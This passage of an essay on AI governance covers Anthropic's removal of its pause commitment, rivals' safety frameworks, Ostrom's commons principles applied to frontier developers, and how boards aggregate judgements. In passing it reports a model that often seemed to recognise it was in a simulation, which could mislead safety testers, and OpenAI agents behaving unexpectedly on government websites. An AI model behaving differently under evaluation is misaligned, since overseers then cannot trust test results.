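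In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. On paper, both arrangements depend on competitors, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception publicly to lower its safeguards, whereas now it can keep the weaker ones without invoking anything.

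### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic starts from the claim that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do. That is correct if a disaster would hit everyone, as most models of the AI race assume. It doesn't follow that one company's share of the risk is unimportant, which was the point of the 2023 footnote.

The next premise is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which has little evidence behind it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". The premise holds only if the pause lasts long enough for the company to lose its position and the companies that overtake it are less careful. A temporary pause of the kind Irving proposes would test the claim with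 limited losses.

Anthropic also argues that no single company can provide the strongest safeguards. In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. But under the 2023 policy, a company that could not secure a model was supposed to stop, so it could still keep the promise, though doing so would be a sacrifice.

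The point about measurement is more persuasive. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Nobody can enforce a pause without being able to tell whether its trigger has been reached. Williams and Freund also justify the change by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a line, because doing so would be so burdensome.

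Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time the higher levels were near, and the American government had not. The company considered defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic presents all this as learning from experience, and new facts may give a promiser good reason to change course. Time inconsistency is different because the reasons for changing course were visible from the start. The trouble with measurement looks like a real discovery, and so, to some extent, does the slowness of government. But competition was not a surprise, since Anthropic had considered reckless rivals in 2023 and written that they would be no excuse. Kydland and Prescott's theory could therefore have predicted the part of Anthropic's argument that rests on collective action.

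### Whether it broke a promise

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have led governments to act, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will drop similar commitments without publishing such reports. They argue that Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

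On the other side, they point out that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place. It promised regular reports on overall risk, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and it promised to try to match a rival's better safeguards when it could do so at similar cost. They approve mainly because the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

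That is a fair defence of the 2026 decision, but it does not settle what people were entitled to believe before then. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might, though he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter under his post replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) asks how far the company benefited from people who acted on its promises. That is the right question, since people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it, because it had promised a pause that it could cancel.

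Other critics had never believed in the pause. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever trusted the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A reader asked him to show where he had said so in advance. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* did make a similar criticism before version 3.0, calling Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading because the text did not strictly require a pause.

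"Broken promise" roughly describes what the public heard, but it describes the text less accurately. Anthropic changed its rule through the procedure it had published, before the rule had required it to pause for any model. The promise was always weak because it included that procedure.

### Pausing without a promise

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. It did not bring back the pause. Among other changes, it redefined the threshold for automated research and lowered the minimum number of staff who must receive unredacted risk reports to 200. Most developments since then have concerned Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company describes as non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached one goal, a better way of finding weaknesses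 in its safeguards, nearly three months early. In October, Anthropic added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the measure as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

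No rule required this delay, and Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company can evidently be cautious without a commitment, but its rivals could not have counted on this pause and cannot count on it to last. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders cannot plan around the company's restraint when it varies in this way.

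Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking. Still, investors apparently did not regard a six-week pause as ruinous, though the pauses that worried Anthropic in February could have lasted much longer.

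### What rivals' frameworks allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their safety frameworks depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

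Google DeepMind kept more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures. Under that wording, it could hold back without any particular act by a rival or any public announcement. Anthropic was heavily criticised a year later for drawing the same distinction between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind probably avoided that reaction because it had never led people to expect a firmer commitment.

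OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0 because it applies only after a rival releases a system. Anthropic could have invoked its exception when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. But all these clauses tie each company's safeguards to those of its competitors, so a single careless developer could give every other company grounds to relax its own. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level sets a minimum for its safeguards, but that minimum may be very low if the rival is careless.

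### Promises that wait for rivals

One proposed remedy reverses the exception, so that a company's promise to be cautious binds it only once its rivals have made the same promise. Some American states have used this device to try to change how the country elects its president. Each state that joins the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agrees to give its electors to the winner of the national vote, but only after states with at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. A state can therefore sign early without putting itself at a disadvantage. The drawback is that the promise may not take effect for years. The compact was still short of 270 votes more than fifteen years after the first state joined.

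A conditional promise removes a developer's fear of being the only cautious one. That is enough to secure cooperation in the trust game described earlier, but in the prisoner's dilemma the promises must also be enforced with a penalty, even after everyone has signed. Signing also proves little about a company's sincerity if the company expects that some rival will always refuse, because it then expects never to have to stop. This is a reason for caution about the executives who have said they would stop if everyone else did.

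Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains similar promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay development until it does.

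These clauses may already matter. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its obligations now depend on the other half of each condition. Competitors are probably too close for the promise about a clear lead to apply. The other promise does not apply if even one relevant competitor, in any country, cannot make a convincing case for safety. Neither promise covers the wide range of situations in which Anthropic has rivals close behind and at least one of them is careless, even though a race is most dangerous then.

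Anthropic's clauses also depend on its own judgment of what rivals do, not on what rivals promise. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could wait for the others to move first. Irving's doubt about conditional pauses applies here too. A stronger version would name the companies whose signatures bring it into force, let an outside body decide whether the condition has been met, and require long public notice before anyone could withdraw. Antitrust lawyers would need to review it first, because rivals who agree to hold back products can resemble a cartel.

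Amodei's November proposals would require every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version whether or not other developers do the same.

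## Rules that a group makes and enforces on itself

A company's promise is weak when the company can rewrite it alone and nobody else can penalise a breach. Rival companies could address both problems by agreeing on common rules and policing one another. Most of the evidence on whether groups can make and enforce their own rules comes from people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals.

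In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. Suppose there are eight herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 16 worth of damage. The owner bears only 2 of the damage and gains 8 overall, while the group as a whole loses 6. If every herder reasons this way, they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought that only private ownership or some form of coercion could prevent this.

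Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and that whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, accepted that Hardin's prediction is generally right for people who are strangers or cannot talk to one another. But people who share a pasture are usually neighbours, and they often make rules. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal compared those that farmers governed with those that a government agency ran. The farmers built their dams from mud, trees and stones, while many of the government systems had modern engineering. After allowing for size and terrain, the farmers' systems were still in better repair, supplied more water and produced larger harvests.

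Government takeovers have sometimes made matters worse. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, and villagers' own rules lost their legal standing. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that the governments then lacked the money and staff to guard these resources, so in practice anyone could use them. Self-government isn't always the answer either. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's 2009 award mentions the oil pools of Texas and Oklahoma, where the failure to privatise caused massive waste in the 1930s.

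Ostrom compared what each user stands to gain and lose from new rules to explain why only some groups organise. The gain, *D*, is a user's benefit under the new rules minus the benefit under the old ones. The costs are those of negotiating the rules (*C*₁), working differently in the short term (*C*₂) and monitoring in the long term (*C*₃). A group can adopt new rules only if *D* is greater than *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃ for every member of some coalition big enough to change the rules. That coalition may write rules that favour its own members, and is more likely to do so when an outside authority enforces them, because the coalition then doesn't bear the cost of making unwilling people comply.

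### Eight principles and a Swiss village

Groups that had governed themselves for generations used very different rules, so Ostrom looked for broader features that their arrangements shared. She set out eight, which she called "design principles", in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, illustrates most of them. Its families farm private plots but have shared the summer pastures and forests above the village for centuries.

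1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In 1483 the residents signed articles under which an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the common pasture. An inventory of 1507 recorded the boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more. Under a rule of 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Owners usually supply labour or fees in proportion to their cattle, and each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent.
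3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. All citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss policy and elect officials.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. A local official enforces the limit on cows and keeps half of each fine. Cheating is hard to hide because someone has to count the cows anyway to divide the cheese.
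5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. The clearest example comes from Japanese mountain villages, where mounted patrols might settle an occasional offence for some cash and sake, but fines could rise to extremely high levels.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Törbel avoids some quarrels by having households stack the timber they cut in roughly equal piles and draw lots for them. In Valencia, Spain, farmers take disputes over irrigation to a water court that meets every week outside the cathedral.
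7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Swiss authorities regard the pasture associations as legitimate.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, several layers of organisation share the work. Törbel's association operates within the village, the canton and the Swiss federation.

The pastures are still productive after five centuries, probably in large part because of the rules. Late marriage and emigration also helped by limiting the number of users until the nineteenth century.

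Principles drawn mainly from successes should also be tested on failures. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) rated 91 studies by how far they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from studies without field evidence.

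The reviewers also examined 77 individual cases, and at least twice as many supported each principle as contradicted it. Support was weakest for layered organisation. Ten of the 28 failed communities for which they had information had monitors. But where it was clear from the studies whom the monitors answered to, 27 of 29 successful communities had monitors who were users or accountable to users, compared with one of nine failed communities.

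These are correlations, and the causes can run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. Cox's team worked at Ostrom's university, and their review depended on what earlier researchers had chosen to record. They also report a complaint that rules can provide for participation while powerful locals or officials make the decisions, and this problem matters for any industry that governs itself.

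### Talk, fines and both together

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used laboratory experiments to separate the effect of fines from that of people talking to one another, which is hard to do in field studies. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword "are but words".

Eight participants each received tokens every round. A token put in a safe market earned 5 cents. If the group put *X* tokens into a common pool, the pool paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the participants shared in proportion to what each had put in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, where one more would add only 5 cents to the payout, the same as in the safe market. But each added token lowers the return on every token in the pool, and the person who adds it bears only part of that loss. Game theory therefore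 predicts that each participant will put in 8 tokens, or 64 in all, which yields 39% of the possible gain over the safe market.

Participants could earn more by cheating on an agreement than by keeping it. If everyone put in 4.5 tokens, an equal share of the best total for the group, each would gain about 40 cents. A lone cheat with 10 tokens could gain 76 cents by putting in all of them, and one with 25 tokens could gain about 102 cents by putting in 20. Ostrom compares participants with few tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and those with many to farmers who have chainsaws.

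The results below are for participants with 25 tokens, as Ostrom gives them in a later handbook chapter.

| What participants could do | Share of the possible gain | After paying fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
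| Talk, with fines that the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Participants who could fine others had to pay a fee each time. They fined so often that they wasted most of what they gained, although a purely selfish player would never pay to fine anyone, since the benefit goes to everyone. A few seem to have fined people in revenge for earlier fines.

According to the theory, talk should also have made no difference, because nobody enforced what the participants agreed. But they settled on quotas and mostly kept to them. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown cheat. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks often worked. Another researcher told participants which strategy would earn the group most, but this had almost no lasting effect. Making the agreement themselves seems to have mattered more than knowing the best strategy.

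The final row of the table needs caution because only six groups had the chance to choose their own fines, and the four that did so may have been more cooperative to begin with. The two that declined reached 56% and broke their agreements 42% of the time, compared with 4% for the four that chose fines. Ostrom gives lower figures in places (−3% for the groups that could do nothing and 62% for those that talked before every round), though the order is the same. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment, published in *Science*, in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens that grew back. Fines again did little good unless people could also talk.

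AI executives can talk to each other, as the participants could, but a developer cannot see how much its rivals are training. The participants learned after each round exactly how much their group's members had taken from the pool. A developer's temptation to cheat also grows with its computing power, as the participants' temptation grew with their supply of tokens.

### Whether AI development is a commons

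An AI model is not a common-pool resource in the ordinary sense, because its developer can refuse access to it and one customer's use takes little away from another's. Chips and electricity are scarce, but their owners can keep others from using them.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy can all be commons. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but the labour of checking, documenting and hosting it is limited, so a community that shares the data needs rules about who contributes. This is a good argument for data cooperatives and public computing centres. It is less relevant to frontier developers, who keep their best models to themselves and whose main problem is the danger they may create for others.

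Protection from that danger is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution. In his example, each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in where the wall is lowest. If seven of eight herders respect their limits, most of the grass survives, but if one of eight landowners builds too low, the whole island may flood.

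AI safety depends partly on the least careful developer, much as a sea wall's protection depends on its lowest section. Suppose that four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 23%. If the four careful developers eliminated their risk, the total would still be 20%. A club of careful developers therefore achieves little against this kind of danger unless it can bring in the careless one or at least slow it down.

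The willingness of governments and the public to let developers carry on is one resource that developers share, much as herders share grass. A serious accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them, so each has a selfish reason to watch the others. That reason is weaker for harms that nobody can trace.

### Few members but an open gate

Frontier developers look like promising candidates for self-government in some ways. There are only a handful of them, their leaders know one another, and they deal with each other repeatedly. But their small number may matter less than it seems. Ostrom reports two studies of irrigation systems, one covering systems with 7 to 300 users and the other covering systems with up to 475, that found no significant relationship between the number of users and how well a system performed.

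Differences in interest seem to be a bigger obstacle. Local fishermen often want to preserve a fishing ground that an industrial fleet can exploit and leave. AI developers differ mainly in who is ahead. For a company trying to catch up, the *D* of a slowdown may be negative even before the company counts any costs.

Clear boundaries are even harder to establish. The village of Törbel could deny grazing rights to a newcomer, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot stop another company from buying chips and hiring researchers. Moonshot AI caught up without belonging to any American group. Restraint by a group's members may even attract new companies, because it leaves more customers for them. Only governments can restrict entry, for example by controlling who gets advanced chips, and they can do so only in part.

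The principle that costs should match benefits fails more seriously. A Törbel farmer who overgrazed the pasture would have less milk the next year, and so would the neighbours who set the rules. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people who have no shares in the companies and no vote in their meetings. Developers could cooperate perfectly and still accept too much risk, because they would weigh only their own losses. Ostrom wrote that outside authorities may need to take a more active role when a group's activities affect people outside it.

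### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments as a group to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nine more developers joined later.

The voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made to the White House included no inspections or penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, and companies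 have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Still, a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise has little more information than the researchers had.

In May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined afterwards. This group included Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies, so it came closer to covering all the important developers. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded those 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These criteria were stricter than the companies' commitment, which even a poor framework could meet.

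The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic, one of the signatories, removed its own policy's commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic may be able to argue that the change is compatible with the Seoul promise, but under the Seoul text nobody has the job of deciding whether it is.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a similar disagreement. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company, which had described the first release as experimental, of violating the Seoul commitments. Valencia's water court would have settled such a dispute within days, but here each side kept its own interpretation. Ostrom warns that people lose their willingness to follow rules when they see others interpreting the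 rules in their own favour.

Both sets of commitments did badly on the fourth, fifth and sixth principles. Academics and campaigners monitored the companies, but they had no inside access and were not accountable to the signatories. Companies that broke a promise faced criticism or no consequence. The companies never tried the arrangement that worked best in the laboratory, an agreement with penalties chosen by the participants, so the scores don't show that developers cannot govern themselves. Penalties for AI developers might begin with a private warning, proceed to a public finding and end with exclusion from shared intelligence about cyberattacks. Exclusion would hurt a company only if the intelligence was valuable, and it might make that company more dangerous.

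### Permission to organise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, notes that they modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and SAFA has no such overseer. Under the principle of layered organisation, SAFA should have an outside overseer, though the evidence for that principle is thin.

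SAFA fits the principle of collective choice for its founders, who will live under rules they wrote. It also resembles the winning coalition in Ostrom's account, because three leading companies could choose standards that suit them and burden smaller rivals, especially if a government later made those standards compulsory.

Törbel's farmers could count their cows together without legal risk, but AI developers' freedom to organise depends on the US government. The companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. In September 2026, Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them if they tried to slow development. A White House accord they signed later that month allows regular meetings on safety standards, but the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the signatories. Austin concludes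 that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and punish the rest.

Ostrom suggests that groups whose members don't trust one another can build trust through small changes that most members follow before they attempt larger ones. On this view, AI companies could sensibly start by reporting incidents to each other, which requires little of them and soon shows who takes part. Incident reporting would not show whether the same companies would accept a delay that cost them billions of dollars.

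### Mistakes that a group may not survive

Self-governing groups learn from their mistakes. In the laboratory, participants tended to put more and more into the pool until returns fell sharply, and then they cut back. Villagers who set a grazing quota too high see the grass thin and lower the quota the next year. Ostrom regarded every new rule as an experiment that might fail, and preferred many small groups trying different rules partly because one group's failure wouldn't ruin the others.

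A group can handle many AI problems by improving its rules after something goes wrong. When OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites, the company stopped training and could correct its procedures. Faulty updates, leaked data and most cyberattacks also leave time to improve the rules, and small initial penalties make sense for them. But if a model caused an irreversible catastrophe, the first clear sign that the rules were too weak would come too late. A mild penalty for a first offence is also the wrong response if that offence could cause such a catastrophe.

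Groups facing rare, irreversible harms have to act on early warnings. Ostrom considers reliable indicators of a resource's condition important to whether people organise at all, and Anthropic's ambiguous results on biological risk suggest that AI developers do not yet have such indicators. Self-government is therefore most promising for frequent, recoverable harms. Rare, irreversible harms call for limits that somebody sets in advance and can enforce on developers who never agreed to them.

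### Whether the public should help to make the rules

If outsiders bear much of the risk, one remedy is to let them help make the rules. Austin argues that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private, and that legitimate governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In polls the article cites, 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

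Ostrom's third principle gives only limited support to the demand for public participation in AI. It concerns the people who use a resource and must follow its rules, and the 1483 articles in Törbel kept outsiders out. The principle works because users know local conditions and are less likely to cheat on rules they helped to write. The demand for public participation in AI rests on a different idea, that people should have a say in risks that others impose on them.

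In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the demand for wide participation. He argues that it duplicates the work of existing democratic institutions and takes time and effort that not everybody can spare, so it may favour those who can. He would rather make the agencies that govern technology more democratic. Another difficulty is that few people can judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge is any good, and a public consultation might take longer than the interval between two model releases.

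The point about duplication is weaker because Congress has left most of these decisions to the companies and the White House. The polls, however, don't prove that the government's policy is undemocratic. Elected governments often go against the majority on a single issue, and it is easy to favour a pause in a survey when you don't have to give anything up for it. American polls also leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect.

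Designing tests takes expertise, so there is good reason to leave it to specialists. But knowing how to build a model gives developers no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should run, or which benefits would justify that risk. A representative group of citizens could set limits on risk every year or two without ruling on each release.

Companies have run small trials of public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. The trial showed that a company can train a model on public views. But participants were asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one, and Anthropic remained free to ignore their answers.

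## How decision rules change the quality of a group's judgement

Whether directors, rival developers or a panel of citizens set the limits on AI, several people have to combine their opinions into one decision. The rule they use affects how often that decision is right, even when they are all honest and want the same thing.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single person. His theorem applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, *p*, of picking the correct answer, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If *n* people vote, and *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

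Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*, and each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right.

If five directors vote on whether a new model is safe to release, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (34.6%), exactly four are right (25.9%), and all five are right (7.8%). With 101 such directors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

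The effect reverses when each member is right less than half the time. If the five directors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding more such directors lowers that figure further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who are usually right can still be usually wrong about some kinds of question, such as those where the evidence misleads. Directors whose past releases all went well could easily fall below one half when judging the first model that is dangerous in a new way.

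A board whose members differ in ability can do better by weighting their votes. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the example of two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right just under 88% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the best two decide alone. If the best two have a vote each and the other three share one, the group is right 93% of the time. But it is hard to know who the best judges are, because a board decides on only a few frontier models and may not learn for years whether it was right.

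The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has a correct answer, but how much risk to accept is partly a matter of values. Boards can also leave the question ambiguous. If one director votes on whether a release would endanger the public and another on whether it would hurt the company, their votes do not correct each other's errors.

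### Five directors and one briefing

Directors seldom form their opinions independently, because they usually read the same briefing from management. In the extreme case, all five directors adopt the briefing's conclusion. If the briefing is right 60% of the time, the board is also right 60% of the time, which is no better than a single director who relied on the same briefing.

Shared evidence also limits the accuracy of a board whose members think for themselves. Suppose the briefing is sound two times in three, and each director is then right 80% of the time. When it is misleading, each director is right only 20% of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right about 65% of the time, instead of the 68% it would reach if their errors were independent. Even a board of thousands could not get above 67%, because it would almost always be wrong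 when the briefing was misleading. Test results could easily mislead a whole board if the model can tell that it is in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to.

Deferring to a respected colleague has a similar effect. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, the members of a large group are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves, but copy an opinion leader 20% of the time. About 68% of the group votes correctly when the leader is right, but only about 48%, just short of a majority, when the leader is wrong. The group is therefore right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time.

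The usual remedy is for members to write down their opinions before any discussion. This is easy to do and prevents them from copying the chair. However, it does not make their opinions independent in the sense the theorem requires, because shared evidence still pushes everyone in the same direction. For their opinions to be independent in that sense, members need separate sources of evidence, such as tests designed by different teams or the views of outside reviewers. Separate investigations are expensive, can delay a release, and give more people access to details of what a dangerous model can do.

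### What only one director knows

Discussion ought to help, because directors can pool what they know. Suppose three facts favour releasing a model and five equally important facts count against it. All five directors know the three favourable facts, but each knows a different one of the five unfavourable facts. In this situation, which psychologists call a hidden profile, every director sees three reasons to release the model and one reason not to, although the board as a whole has more reasons to hold it back.

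*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups can identify the best option when each member has only part of the information. In a mock political caucus, each participant read incomplete descriptions of the candidates that were biased against the best one. Group members could have corrected this bias by combining what they had read, but groups tended to choose the candidate whom most members had favoured at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussion indicated that it tended to preserve the participants' biased views of the candidates.

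Later research found the same pattern. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Experts have this problem too. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosing hypothetical cases were more likely to bring up information that all three had than information that only one had, and they brought up the shared information earlier.

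Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows partly because more people can bring them up. If each of five directors has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all of them know has an 83% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, also reviews research which found that people best remember the facts that support their first impression. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports an experiment in which groups chose a professor for a teaching award. The amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions, but the amount of shared information did not.

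One remedy is to require the group to hear dissent, for example by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which can make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, and a devil's advocate may not know the missing fact. A more direct remedy would be for the chair to ask each director, and the staff who ran the tests, what they know that is not in the briefing.

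Groups tend to stick with the option that most members preferred before they talked. Writing opinions down first could make this worse, because a director who has recorded a vote may be more reluctant to change it. A board could reduce this risk by collecting facts and doubts in writing before the meeting and collecting votes only afterwards.

### Voting on reasons or on the decision

Even directors who share all their information can contradict themselves as a group. Suppose a company's rule is to hold back a release if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. Three directors vote as follows.

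| Director | The model is dangerous | The safeguards are inadequate | Hold the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for holding the release and then votes to go ahead. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise even when the final vote is unanimous. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Most agree that the danger is serious, most that the equipment would work, and most that they could bear the loss, yet all three oppose the purchase. A board could also contradict itself without noticing if it held the votes at separate meetings.

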